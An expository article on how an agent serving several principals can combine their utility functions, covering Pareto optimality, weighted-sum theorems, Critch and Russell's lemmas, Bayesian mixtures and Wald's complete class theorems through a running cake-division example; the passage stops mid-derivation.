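# Combining several utility functions in one agent: Pareto optimality, Bayesian mixtures and social choice

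## Utility functions, policies and Pareto optimality

An agent often has to act for several parties at once. A trustee runs one fund for several heirs, and a board runs one company for shareholders who disagree about its purpose. A single person faces the same problem when they want both a high income and a lot of free time. Each person, institution or value system whose wishes the agent serves is a *principal*. A *utility function* describes a principal's wishes by assigning a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the principal likes better. With one principal, the agent's task is, in theory, simply to make this number as high as possible. With several principals, the agent must still choose a single course of action, and whatever raises one principal's utility will often lower another's.

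Decision theory is about how a single agent should choose, and social choice theory is about how to turn many people's preferences into one decision or ranking. The best-known proposal for combining utility functions, which has support from both fields, is to multiply each function by a fixed weight and maximise the sum. To see what would justify this and what the weights could mean, we first need to know what the utility values represent.

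*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to divide a cake between them. The robot can give Alice the whole cake, give each of them half, or give Bob the whole cake. Alice values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Bob values his own share in the same way, and neither cares what the other gets.

### What the numbers mean

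Any increasing series of numbers would represent Alice's preference for more cake over less, but the particular values 0, 20 and 30 also represent how she ranks *lotteries*. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of the whole cake and a 30% chance of none. Its *expected utility* is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For this lottery, that is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 0 = 21. Half the cake has a utility of 20, so Alice would rather take the gamble than accept half for certain. If the chance of the whole cake were 60%, the expected utility would be 18, and she would take the half.

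Why should anyone rank gambles by an average? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1947. They proved that a person whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms ranks them exactly as if by the expected value of some utility function. The converse is also true: anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. In plain words, they are:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
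- *Transitivity*: a person who likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
- *Continuity*: if M lies between L and N in the person's ranking, then some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
- *Independence*: if the person prefers L to M, then a coin toss between L and some third lottery N is better than the same coin toss between M and N, and likewise for a coin with any bias, so long as it leaves some chance of L or M.

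The proof builds the utility function, starting with 0 for Alice's worst outcome, no cake, and 1 for her best, the whole cake. By continuity, Alice finds half a cake exactly as good as some chance of winning the whole cake and otherwise getting nothing. If that chance is two thirds, the utility of half a cake is two thirds. By independence, Alice can replace the half cake in any lottery with this gamble without changing how good the lottery is to her. An even chance of half a cake or none then becomes a one-in-three chance of the whole cake. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, and that chance equals the lottery's expected utility. Alice prefers whichever lottery gives the larger chance. Multiplying the utilities by 30 gives the values 0, 20 and 30.

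Utility in this sense represents choices between gambles. It need not measure pleasure, and a principal's utility function may well include concern for other people. The axioms are also open to dispute. Continuity rules out a person who would not accept even the smallest risk to one good for any amount of another. Independence has been criticized more. People violate it in well-known experiments, and most rival theories of choice under risk weaken or drop it.

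### Scale and zero point

Assigning 0 and 1 to Alice's worst and best outcomes was a convention, as was the later multiplication by 30. If a function *u* represents someone's preferences, then so does *a·u* + *b* for any positive number *a* and any number *b*, because neither change affects which of two lotteries has the higher expected value. The same is true of problems with many steps. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that multiplying all of an agent's rewards by one positive factor, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which policies are best.

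This rescaling doesn't change which of two differences in a single person's utility is larger, and the person's choices show which one is. According to Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the step from A to A′ is worth more to someone than the step from B to B′ exactly when that person prefers an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A. For example, Alice's first half of the cake is worth 20 to her and the second half only 10. The test here is whether she prefers a certain half to an even chance of all or nothing, and she does.

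No such test exists between two people, because people's choices among their own gambles don't reveal whether Alice's first half-cake matters more than Bob's. Social choice theorists call this cardinal measurability without interpersonal comparability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines this to mean that one can rescale and shift each person's function separately without losing any information.

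Rescaling one person's utility function can change which option has the highest sum. With the original numbers, halving the cake gives a total of 40, and either of the other divisions gives 30. Multiplying Bob's function by 10 doesn't change his preferences, but halving then gives 20 + 200 = 220, while giving Bob the whole cake gives 300. Adding 100 to Bob's function instead raises all three totals equally and leaves their order unchanged. The ranking therefore depends on the functions' relative units but not on their zero points, which is why Harsanyi holds that utilitarians must be able to compare people's utility differences but need not compare their levels. Someone has to fix the relative units before the sum means anything, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't determine them. Alice and Bob both have utilities of 0, 20 and 30 in the example, but this is no evidence that they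 enjoy cake equally.

### Histories, policies and priors

The cake example involves one decision, but most agents act repeatedly and learn as they go. Critch and Russell model this as a partially observed decision problem with a fixed number of steps, a standard tool in artificial intelligence and operations research. At each step, the environment is in a state that the agent may not be able to see. The agent receives an observation, whose probabilities depend on the state, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. After the last step, a principal's utility function assigns a number to the whole sequence of states.

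A *history* is the ordered list of the agent's observations and actions so far, or of states and actions if the agent can see the states. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every possible history, an action or a set of probabilities for the available actions. Grand-Clément distinguishes these general policies from simpler kinds, the simplest of which assigns one fixed action to each state, regardless of what happened earlier. Policies that depend on the whole history can be hard to store. Randomised policies can also be hard to use in practice. For example, a hospital that followed one would choose treatments partly at random and would have to explain this to its doctors.

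Critch and Russell allow the utility function to depend on the sequence of states in any way. Much of the literature makes the narrower assumption that utility is a sum of rewards, one per step, with later rewards counting for less.

Here, the probabilities in the problem are degrees of belief, as many theorists take them to be. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought of them as objective chances, like those of a fair die, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that the formalism doesn't require a particular interpretation. A principal's *prior* consists of that principal's probabilities, before the agent has observed anything, for how the environment behaves and how observations depend on it.

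Once a principal has a prior and a utility function, every policy becomes a lottery over sequences of states, and its value to principal *j* is an ordinary expected utility:

E*ʲ*[U*ʲ*; π] = the sum, over all sequences of states *s*, of P*ʲ*(*s*; π) × U*ʲ*(*s*)

where π is the policy, U*ʲ* is the principal's utility function and P*ʲ*(*s*; π) is the probability that the principal gives to the sequence *s* if the agent follows π. Two principals with different priors will see two different lotteries in the same policy. In the cake example as it stands there is nothing to disagree about, because each action has a certain result.

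### Pareto optimality and the achievable set

With two principals, a policy's expected utilities form a pair. Halving the cake gives (20, 20), with Alice's number first. One pair *dominates* another if it is at least as high in every entry and higher in at least one. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* (after the economist Vilfredo Pareto) if no available policy has a pair that dominates its own, so any policy that is better for one principal is worse for another.

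A weaker notion appears, for instance, in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A policy is *weakly* Pareto-optimal if no policy is better for all the principals at once. Such a policy may still fail to be Pareto-optimal, because another policy may be better for some principals and worse for none. Suppose that half a cake satisfied Bob completely, so that a half and a whole were both worth 20 to him. Giving Bob everything would yield (0, 20), which is weakly optimal because no policy could give Bob more than 20. But it is not Pareto-optimal, because cutting the cake would yield (20, 20), which is better for Alice and no worse for Bob. The difference matters for weighted sums, because a principal with a weight of zero can lose out in this way.

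The *achievable set* consists of all the pairs that the available policies can produce. With more principals, the pairs become longer lists, or vectors, and the definition is the same. The theory relies mainly on the shape of this set. Critch and Russell assume that the agent can draw one of several policies at random at the start and then follow it to the end. The expected utilities of such a *policy mixture* are the averages of those of its component policies, weighted by their probabilities of being drawn. So if two points are achievable, every point on the straight line between them is achievable too, which means the set is convex. It also has flat sides and finitely many corners, because with finitely many steps, actions and observations, there are only finitely many policies that never randomise, and every other policy has the same expected utilities as some mixture of those.

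Much the same is true when the process runs forever and later rewards are discounted, provided that the agent can see the state. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, explain the shape using the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each combination of state and action. Expected utility is linear in those shares, and the possible shares form a convex body with flat sides. Deterministic policies again reach all the corners, according to *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024).

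For the cake, a policy is three probabilities: *p* for giving all of it to Alice, *q* for halving it and *r* for giving all of it to Bob. The expected utilities are 30*p* + 20*q* for Alice and 20*q* + 30*r* for Bob. The achievable set is the triangle with corners (30, 0), (20, 20) and (0, 30). Tossing a fair coin for the whole cake gives (15, 15), and halving is better for both Alice and Bob. Tossing a fair coin to choose between giving Alice the whole cake and halving it gives (25, 10), which no policy dominates. The Pareto-optimal points, called the *Pareto front*, are the two sides of the triangle that meet at (20, 20).

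Giving Alice the whole cake is also on the front, since any other division would leave her worse off, so Pareto optimality is not a standard of fairness. It is a good starting point because it doesn't require comparing different people's utilities. Multiplying Bob's utilities by 10 stretches the triangle to (30, 0), (20, 200) and (0, 300), but the same policies remain Pareto-optimal. Without such comparisons, however, a whole front of policies remains, and something else has to determine which one to choose.

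### One policy, one ranking, or one rule

The phrase "combining utility functions" covers three different tasks, and results about one of them often turn up in arguments about another.

Choosing a policy is the least demanding task. The principals, their utility functions and the decision problem are fixed, and the robot only has to pick one point on the Pareto front, without ranking the others.

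Building a group preference means ranking all lotteries on behalf of Alice and Bob together, including those that neither would choose. The robot can halve the cake without deciding whether (25, 10) is better or worse for the pair than (0, 30), but a group preference must include that comparison. John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem is about group preferences of this kind. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2018) presents it for one fixed list of individual utility functions and a moral observer who is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the individuals are. If the individuals and the observer all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the observer's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant.

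The extra demand matters even for the cake. A robot that gave Alice the whole cake on Monday and, in a separate problem, gave Bob the whole cake on Tuesday would have chosen a Pareto-optimal policy each time. Yet no group preference of Harsanyi's kind that also respects unanimous strict preferences could rank both of these outcomes above halving. If it did, then by independence, it would also have to rank a coin toss between them above halving, but Alice and Bob both prefer halving, which gives each an expected utility of 20, compared with 15 for the coin toss.

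Finding a general rule is more ambitious still. Social choice theorists call a list of preferences or utility functions, one per member of the group, a *profile*. Kenneth Arrow asked whether any acceptable rule could produce a group ranking from every possible profile. Some of his conditions make sense only for a rule that covers many profiles. His independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is unrelated to the independence axiom above, limits how the rule's output may differ from one profile to another, so it does not apply to a problem with one profile. Harsanyi's original theorem does not supply a general rule. d'Aspremont and Mongin discuss an objection by the economist Amartya Sen that the theorem's weights may depend on the utility functions they multiply. If Bob's tastes changed, the theorem would still guarantee a weighted sum, but possibly with new weights for both of them.

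Even specialists conflate these tasks. Critch and Russell credit Harsanyi with showing that, for principals who share a prior, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. That result is true, but it concerns the choice of a policy and follows from the shape of the achievable set. It does not require Harsanyi's premise that the group itself has preferences that obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a reader who rejects that premise can still accept the weighted sum for the robot. Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that cover all preference profiles, so it does not rule out dividing this one cake.

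## Why a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of utilities

The weights enter through a theorem about the shape of the achievable set. Suppose that an agent serves any finite number of principals and can draw its policy at random from those available. Then for every Pareto-optimal policy π there are weights w¹, w² and so on, none of them negative and not all zero, such that no available policy gives a higher value than π does of

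w¹ × E¹[U¹; π] + w² × E²[U²; π] + …

Only the ratios between the weights matter, so we can scale the weights to add up to 1. Each principal's expected utility is calculated using that principal's own prior, and the theorem holds whether or not the priors agree. If they agree, the weighted sum of the expected utilities equals the expected value of the single function w¹U¹ + w²U² + …, and the agent acts as if that were its utility function.

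### The proof

With two principals, we can draw the whole proof. The horizontal axis is Alice's expected utility, the vertical axis is Bob's, and *p* is the point that some Pareto-optimal policy produces.

The achievable set is convex because the agent can reach any point on the line between two achievable points by choosing randomly between their policies.

The points that are strictly better than *p* for both Alice and Bob fill the quadrant above and to the right of *p*. None of them is achievable, because *p* comes from a Pareto-optimal policy. Some of them are arbitrarily close to *p*, so *p* lies on the boundary of the achievable set.

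The achievable set and the quadrant are therefore two convex sets with no point in common. By the separating hyperplane theorem, we can draw a straight line with one set on each side. (With three principals the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane, the equivalent in higher dimensions.) The line must pass through *p*, because *p* is in the achievable set and the quadrant contains points arbitrarily close to *p*.

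The weights are the components of a *normal vector*, a vector perpendicular to the line. Let (w¹, w²) be the normal vector that points to the quadrant's side. The sum w¹*x* + w²*y* is constant along the line, higher on the quadrant's side and lower on the other. So no achievable point has a higher sum than *p*.

We still have to rule out negative weights. Suppose w¹ were negative. The quadrant contains points with *x* as large as we like, and for a large enough *x* the weighted sum would be less than its value at *p*. Those points would be on the wrong side of the line, which is impossible. The same argument applies to w².

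*Proof of fungibility theorem* (2013), by LessWrong contributor Nisan, proves a version of the result for any finite list of utility functions. Nisan compares the achievable set with the set of points that are at least as good as *p* under every utility function. The sets touch at *p*, so Nisan approximates each from the inside with a growing sequence of smaller sets, separates each pair of smaller sets with a hyperplane, and takes the limit of the hyperplanes.

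Nisan also points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that a Pareto-optimal policy exists. Suppose the robot could give Alice any share of the cake short of the whole, and Bob didn't want any. Whatever share she got, a slightly larger one would be better for her and no worse for Bob. A Pareto-optimal policy exists if the achievable set is bounded and contains its boundary. Both conditions hold in problems with finitely many steps, actions and observations.

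### The weights for the cake

Let *w* be the weight on Alice's utility and 1 − *w* the weight on Bob's. The weighted sum is 30*w* if Alice gets the whole cake, 30(1 − *w*) if Bob does, and 20*w* + 20(1 − *w*) = 20 if they each get half. The robot gives Alice the whole cake if 30*w* is more than 20, which means *w* is above 2/3. It gives Bob the whole cake if *w* is below 1/3, and halves the cake if *w* is between those values.

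When Alice's weight is exactly 2/3, giving her the whole cake and halving it both score 20. So does every mixture of the two, including the fair coin toss that yields (25, 10). In the drawing, the separating line at this weight lies along the side of the triangle from (30, 0) to (20, 20). As Alice's weight falls from 2/3 to 1/3, the line pivots around the corner (20, 20) until it lies along the other side that meets that corner.

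The same method works for less symmetrical problems. Stuart Armstrong's post *Let's split the cake* plots a bargaining problem with the outcomes (−1, 2), (2, 10), (4, 9), (5, 7) and (6, 3). All but the first are Pareto-optimal. Comparing neighbouring outcomes gives the weights at which the best outcome changes. Between (4, 9) and (5, 7), the first player gains 1 and the second loses 2, so the two outcomes tie when the first player's weight is twice the second's, or 2/3 of the total. The other two changes come at 1/3 and 4/5. With equal weights, the best outcome is (4, 9). When Armstrong multiplies the first player's utilities by five, which has the same effect as weights of 5/6 and 1/6, the best outcome becomes (6, 3).

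The cake thresholds shift in the same way. If Bob's utilities were ten times as large, Alice would need a weight above 20/21 instead of 2/3 to get the whole cake.

### Why the agent must be able to randomise

Suppose the robot cuts so badly that half a cake is worth only 12 to either of them. If it can't randomise, its options are (30, 0), (12, 12) and (0, 30). None of these dominates another, so halving the cake is Pareto-optimal. But halving doesn't maximise the weighted sum for any weights *w* and 1 − *w*, because its weighted sum is always 12, while the larger of 30*w* and 30(1 − *w*) is at least 15.

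If the robot can toss a coin to decide who gets the whole cake, it can achieve expected utilities of (15, 15). This is better than (12, 12) for both Alice and Bob, so halving the cake is no longer Pareto-optimal and isn't a counterexample to the theorem. Randomising fills in any dent in the Pareto front, so the points that were inside the dent are no longer on the front.

Alice and Bob might dislike settling the matter by a coin toss. If so, their utility functions should reflect this, and the toss may be worth less than 15 to each. Their dislike is then a reason not to value the toss as the average of the two outcomes. For principals who do value it that way, an objection to randomising needs a different basis, such as a hospital's need to justify each treatment it chooses.

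Randomising is only needed to make the achievable set convex. Once the weights are fixed, the agent can do as well without it in a problem with finitely many steps, actions and observations, because a randomised policy's weighted sum is an average of the weighted sums of deterministic policies, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

### Randomising one step at a time

Critch and Russell assume a random draw at the start, which doesn't quite fit their definition of a policy. They define a policy as a rule that turns a history into probabilities of actions, and such a rule can't depend on the result of the draw unless the history includes it.

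Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, showed how to replace the opening draw with randomisation at each step. Their model was sortition, the ancient Athenian practice of choosing officials by lot. Let *h* be a history that ends with an observation, let *hy* be the same history followed by action *y*, and let P*ᵢ*(*h*) be the product of the probabilities that policy *i* gives to the actions in *h*, each at the point where it occurred. For a draw that selects policy *i* with probability *aᵢ*, the combined policy σ takes action *y* with probability

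σ(*y* | *h*) = [*a₁*P*₁*(*hy*) + … + *aₙ*P*ₙ*(*hy*)] / [*a₁*P*₁*(*h*) + … + *aₙ*P*ₙ*(*h*)]

If the denominator is zero, the history can never arise under σ, so the agent may take any action. Alexander and colleagues give every action the same probability in that case.

For example, suppose the robot has to carry the cake past two junctions. Two left turns lead to Alice's house, two right turns lead to Bob's, and any other route leads to neither. One fair coin toss at the start always gets the cake to one of them, whereas a new toss at each junction would take it to neither house half the time. Under the formula, the robot turns left at the first junction with probability 1/2. If it does, the probability of another left turn is (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1, because only the policy of going to Alice's could have produced the first.

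When the component policies are themselves random, the actions are less decisive evidence of which policy was drawn. Suppose that at every junction one policy turns left with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5, and that each policy is equally likely to be drawn. The combined policy turns left at the first junction with probability 0.7. After a left turn, it turns left again with probability 0.53/0.7, or about 0.76, because the first turn made the left-leaning policy more likely. Alexander and colleagues compare the combined policy to someone who believes that one of the policies is choosing the actions, doesn't know which, and updates by Bayes' rule after each action. The uncertainty is about which policy the agent is following, not which principal counts.

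Multiplying the fractions along a whole history shows why the method works. Each denominator cancels the numerator before it, which leaves *a₁*P*₁*(*h*) + … + *aₙ*P*ₙ*(*h*), so each history has the same probability as it would with an opening draw. The formula doesn't depend on how the environment behaves, so two principals with different priors will each expect the same utility from σ as from the opening draw, even if they disagree about how likely each observation is.

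The agent does need to remember its own past actions. Policies in Critch and Russell's model can use the full history, so their mixing assumption doesn't let the agent achieve anything it couldn't already.

### Weights of zero

Critch and Russell state the theorem for two principals as their Polytope Lemma (a polytope is a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, such as the cake's triangle). According to the lemma, a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises the weighted sum for some non-negative weights that add up to 1. The proof above shows that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises such a sum, but the converse is false as stated.

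Suppose the robot could also give Alice the whole cake and scratch Bob's car, for utilities of (30, −5). Alice doesn't care about the car, so she also gets 30 if the robot gives her the cake and leaves the car alone. With weights of 1 on Alice and 0 on Bob, both policies maximise the weighted sum, but (30, 0) dominates (30, −5).

The simplest fix is to require every weight to be positive. A policy that dominated another would then have a higher weighted sum, so no policy can dominate one with the highest sum. Johannes Treutlein says in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that non-negative weights guarantee only weak Pareto optimality, while strictly positive weights guarantee full Pareto optimality. We could also keep the zero weight and add a tie-break, so that the robot chooses the policy that is best for Bob among those that are best for Alice. Or we could keep the lemma's wording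 and read "Pareto-optimal" in the weak sense, which makes both halves of the lemma true.

If the achievable utilities form a polytope, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum with positive weights, even a policy that gives Alice the whole cake. With two principals, suppose a Pareto-optimal point is the best one for Alice, so that it maximises the sum with weights of 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob. Any corner that is better for Bob must be worse for Alice, or it would dominate the original point. Each of these corners has an exchange rate, which is Alice's loss per unit of Bob's gain. For the cake, the rate is a half for moving from (30, 0) to (20, 20) and one for moving to (0, 30). Because there are finitely many corners, the lowest rate is above zero. If the ratio of Bob's weight to Alice's is positive but below that rate, no corner has a higher weighted sum than the original point,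 so no mixture of corners does either. The result extends to any number of principals.

The lemma is therefore correct for Critch and Russell's problems if its weights are required to be strictly positive. They derive their later theorems from the lemma, so those theorems need the same change.

With infinitely many options, the lowest exchange rate may not exist. Suppose the robot can cut the cake anywhere, and each person's utility is the square root of their share. If Alice gets a share *s*, the result is (√*s*, √(1 − *s*)), and these points form a quarter of a circle with radius 1. Giving Alice everything produces (1, 0), which is Pareto-optimal because every other division is worse for her. Giving Bob 1% of the cake instead raises his utility by 0.1 and lowers Alice's by about 0.005, a ratio of 20 to 1. If he gets only 0.01%, the ratio is 200 to 1, and it grows without limit as his piece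 shrinks. Maximising the weighted sum therefore gives Bob some cake unless his weight is exactly zero. With weights of 0.9 on Alice and 0.1 on Bob, he gets about 1.2%. The point (1, 0) also requires a zero weight on Bob if the possible results form a full disc.

When the Pareto front is curved, maximising a weighted sum with non-negative weights can select policies that are not Pareto-optimal, and requiring positive weights can exclude some that are. When the set of achievable utility vectors is a polytope, as it is in finite problems, a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises a weighted sum with positive weights.

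### Ties and flat sides

Even when all the weights are positive, they may not determine what the agent does. With a weight of 2/3 on Alice, the weighted sum is the same whether the robot gives Bob half the cake or none of it. If Alice and Bob want the coin toss between these options, which yields (25, 10), they have to specify it separately. They could also have the robot choose Alice's weight at random, for example 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability. It would then give her the whole cake at 0.9 and half of it at 0.5.

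The problem is worst when the whole front is a single straight line. In *If you don't know the name of the game, just tell …*, a sequel to the post with the pentagon, Armstrong mentions two people who have to divide €10 and whose utilities are the amounts they receive. Equal weights give every division the same total, and a weight of 0.51 on one person gives that person all of the money, so no weights single out an even split.

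Armstrong assumes some tie-breaking rule and calls such ties rare, in the sense that weights picked at random would seldom produce one. But in a finite problem with two principals, every point on the Pareto front that isn't a corner lies on a flat side, so it maximises a weighted sum only when it ties with the other points on that side.

At a corner, the weights determine the policy, but a range of weights gives the same policy. Someone who sees the robot halve the cake can infer only that Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3.

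### Where the theorem comes from

Economists have used the same geometry for much longer to study markets. Their second welfare theorem, as Elija Perrier (2026) summarises it, is that prices and wealth transfers can bring about any Pareto-efficient allocation, given convexity and some regularity conditions. The proof also uses a hyperplane through a Pareto-optimal point, but the axes are quantities of goods rather than utilities, so the normal vector gives a price for each good instead of a weight for each person.

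Armstrong arrived at the theorem through bargaining between players who don't yet know which game they will face. Suppose two players can divide a few euros, or one of them can take an aircraft carrier and leave the other with nothing, but they don't yet know which of them will have that option. If they wait to find out and then apply the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a standard bargaining method, the player with the option gets the carrier with probability 1/2, so each player's chance beforehand is 1/4. If they agree in advance that whoever has the option may take the carrier, each has a 1/2 chance, which both prefer.

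Armstrong proved that an agreement that is Pareto-optimal in advance must maximise U¹ + μU² in every game that might come up, with the same μ each time. A Pareto-optimal agreement maximises this weighted sum for the situation as a whole, for some μ. If the players fell short of the maximum in one game, changing the outcome of that game alone would raise the overall sum, which is already as high as it can be. One commenter with an economics degree thought this too trivial to mention, and added that μ is a conversion factor between two units, like apples per orange.

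Nisan restated the result in *A fungibility theorem* (2013) for one person with several values, such as their own welfare, their family's welfare and the survival of civilisation. The ratio of two weights is then the rate at which the person should trade one value for the other. Nisan regards the second welfare theorem as virtually the same theorem with a different interpretation, and notes that the proof is basically the same as that of the complete class theorem in statistics. Whether this gives people a reason to merge their values is a separate question.

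Commenters on Nisan's post objected that the weights may depend on the options. The theorem guarantees that some weights fit a given Pareto-optimal choice from an achievable set, but not that the same weights fit the agent's choices from every other set. Common bargaining rules, for example, choose a Pareto-optimal point every time but need new weights when the options change. The reply was that an agent with a prior over the options it will face can treat its whole future as a single choice of policy. If that policy is Pareto-optimal under the prior, one set of weights covers every situation to which the prior gives some probability.

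## Reading the weights as probabilities

If the weights add up to 1, they can be read as probabilities, as Critch and Russell do. An agent with weights of 0.6 on Alice and 0.4 on Bob acts exactly like an agent that has only one principal and thinks there is a 60% chance that the principal is Alice and a 40% chance that it is Bob.

### A hidden coin

The construction starts from two decision problems, one for each principal, with the same actions, observations and number of steps. Alice and Bob may disagree about everything else, including what states the world can be in. Before the first step, a coin lands on 1 with probability w¹ or on 2 with probability w². If it lands on 1, the world works as Alice believes, and her utility function scores the result. If it lands on 2, Bob's beliefs and utility function apply instead. The agent never sees how the coin landed. This single decision problem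 is a *Bayesian mixture* of the original two.

Let B be the coin's result. For any policy π, we can work out the expected utility in the mixture in three lines:

E[U; π] = P(B = 1) × E[U | B = 1; π] + P(B = 2) × E[U | B = 2; π]

= w¹ × E[U | B = 1; π] + w² × E[U | B = 2; π]

= w¹ × E¹[U¹; π] + w² × E²[U²; π]

The first line splits the expectation according to how the coin landed. The second substitutes the coin's probabilities. The third holds because, if the coin landed on 1, the world follows Alice's probabilities and U is her utility function, and likewise for Bob. The same π appears in both terms because the agent can't see the coin and so can't choose a different policy for each result.

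The last line is the weighted sum from the previous section, so a policy is best for the mixture if it maximises that sum. It follows that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it is optimal for the Bayesian mixture with some strictly positive weights, which is Critch and Russell's Mixture Lemma. Their Polytope Lemma has the same condition on the weights. If the coin were certain to land on 1, Bob's utility would have zero weight, and a robot that gave Alice the cake and scratched Bob's car would still be optimal.

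The lemma is useful because we know how to solve single decision problems. We can start at the last step, find the best action after each possible history, then work backwards, treating the later choices as fixed. Critch and Russell point out that this works for any utility function on whole sequences of states, so we can find Pareto-optimal policies the same way.

### The other kind of coin

A policy mixture also involves a coin, but that coin chooses the agent's policy. The cake shows the difference:

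| Policy | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Expected utility in a Bayesian mixture with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets the whole cake | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Each gets half | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Bob gets the whole cake | 0 | 30 | 15 |

A policy mixture averages rows, so a fair draw between the top and bottom rows gives (15, 15), which is still one number for each principal. A Bayesian mixture averages the two utilities within each row and gives one number per policy, so it ranks the policies.

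An agent in a Bayesian mixture need not randomise, so a 50% probability that Alice is the one who counts is no reason to obey her half the time. When a fair hidden coin determines who counts, the robot halves the cake. If it tossed another coin to decide whose wishes to follow, Alice and Bob would each expect 15 instead of 20.

### Possible worlds in place of people

The statistician Abraham Wald studied the same mathematics with possible worlds in place of principals. In his setting, a statistician doesn't know which of several possible worlds is actual. They make an observation, whose probability depends on the world, and then take an action, whose loss also depends on the world. A *decision rule* gives an action for each observation, and its *risk* in a world is its expected loss there. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it, which is Pareto optimality with low risk in place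 of high utility. A *Bayes rule* for a given prior has the lowest average risk, with each world weighted by its prior probability.

Wald's complete class theorems connect the two ideas. A class of rules is *complete* if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it. Wald proved that, under strong assumptions of compactness and continuity, the Bayes rules form a complete class, so every admissible rule is a Bayes rule (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021, *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*). The simplest version assumes only that there are finitely many worlds, observations and actions. In that case, according to Rougier's *Statistical Decision Theory* (2015), a rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for some prior that gives every world a positive probability.

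Abram Demski's LessWrong post *Complete Class* (2018) illustrates the theorem with two worlds and three actions worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1), where the first number is the utility in the first world. Neither of the other actions dominates (2, 2), yet it does not maximise expected utility under any prior, because one of the other two always has an expected utility of at least 5.5. As with the badly cut cake, randomising removes the conflict, because a fair coin toss between (1, 10) and (10, 1) has an expected utility of 5.5 in both worlds and so dominates (2, 2).

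Demski then relabels the worlds as people. The proof still applies because it requires only a list of utility functions over the same actions and a hyperplane that separates the achievable points from the better ones, not any uncertainty. The components of the hyperplane's normal vector are prior probabilities if the utility functions belong to worlds, and weights if they belong to people. Demski calls this coincidence a "mathematical pun" and warns that two quantities can come from the same argument without being the same thing.

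### Priors that rule a world out

Demski originally stated the theorem for finitely many worlds and actions, with a prior that gives every world a positive probability. A commenter objected with an example that has infinitely many actions. Suppose someone predicts a probability *p* that a coin will land heads, and their loss is (1 − *p*)² if it lands heads and *p*² if it lands tails. Predicting 0 is admissible, because every other prediction does worse if the coin lands tails. But the best prediction for someone who gives heads a probability of *q* is *q*, so predicting 0 is a Bayes rule only for someone who gives heads a probability of 0.

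Demski conceded that the proof had a gap, because the normal vector of the separating hyperplane has no negative components but may have some that are zero. Demski suspected that the claim still held for finitely many actions, and Rougier's version of the theorem confirms this. However, Rougier's proof does not fully justify this step. Rougier argues that the components must be positive because any decrease in the risk at an admissible point leads out of the achievable set. That is also true of a disc, where some admissible points require a zero component. The claim holds in the finite case because there is a lowest exchange rate between corners, as in the previous section. There is no lowest rate in the coin example or for the cake that the robot can cut anywhere.

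Social choice theorists face the same problem. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) uses the standard term "proper" for efficient points that maximise some weighted sum with strictly positive weights. It notes that not all efficient points are proper.

There are two ways to cover the remaining points. One, from *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020), is to apply several sets of weights in succession. We keep the options with the highest weighted sum under the first set, then keep the best of those under the next set, and so on. A utility vector is Pareto-optimal if and only if it survives some finite sequence in which the weights are eventually all positive. For the robot that might scratch Bob's car, we could start with a weight of 1 on Alice and 0 on Bob, then use equal weights to break the tie in Bob's favour.

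Duanmu and colleagues keep a single prior but allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. They show that a rule is admissible if and only if it is at least as good as every other ordinary rule under some such prior that gives each world a positive probability. The result needs no assumptions about compactness or continuity. In the coin example, if heads has infinitesimal probability *q*, raising the prediction from 0 to an ordinary positive number *p* changes the expected loss by *p*² − 2*pq*, which is positive because *q* is so small. Predicting 0 is therefore the best ordinary rule, even though the prior gives heads a positive probability.

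Even in the finite case, the theorem doesn't require people to act on their own beliefs. Someone who is 99% sure that the coin will land heads, but predicts 10%, is following an admissible rule, because 10% would be the right prediction for someone with different beliefs. The commenter who raised the coin example made the same point about groups, arguing that weights can rationalise any Pareto-optimal outcome after the fact, but that doesn't mean they produced it.

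### Why a weight alone is not a belief

We can measure an ordinary belief by offering bets. To find out how likely Alice thinks rain is, we could ask whether she would rather win €10 if it rains or €10 if she draws a red ball from an urn, and change the proportion of red balls until she has no preference. This works as long as €10 is worth the same to her in wet weather as in dry.

We can't run such a test on the hidden coin. It would require a prize that is exactly as good by Alice's utility function if the coin lands on 1 as it is by Bob's if the coin lands on 2, but Alice's and Bob's preferences don't determine how the units of their utilities compare.

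As a result, we can shift any factor between a weight and a utility function:

w¹ × U¹ = (w¹ / 2) × (2U¹)

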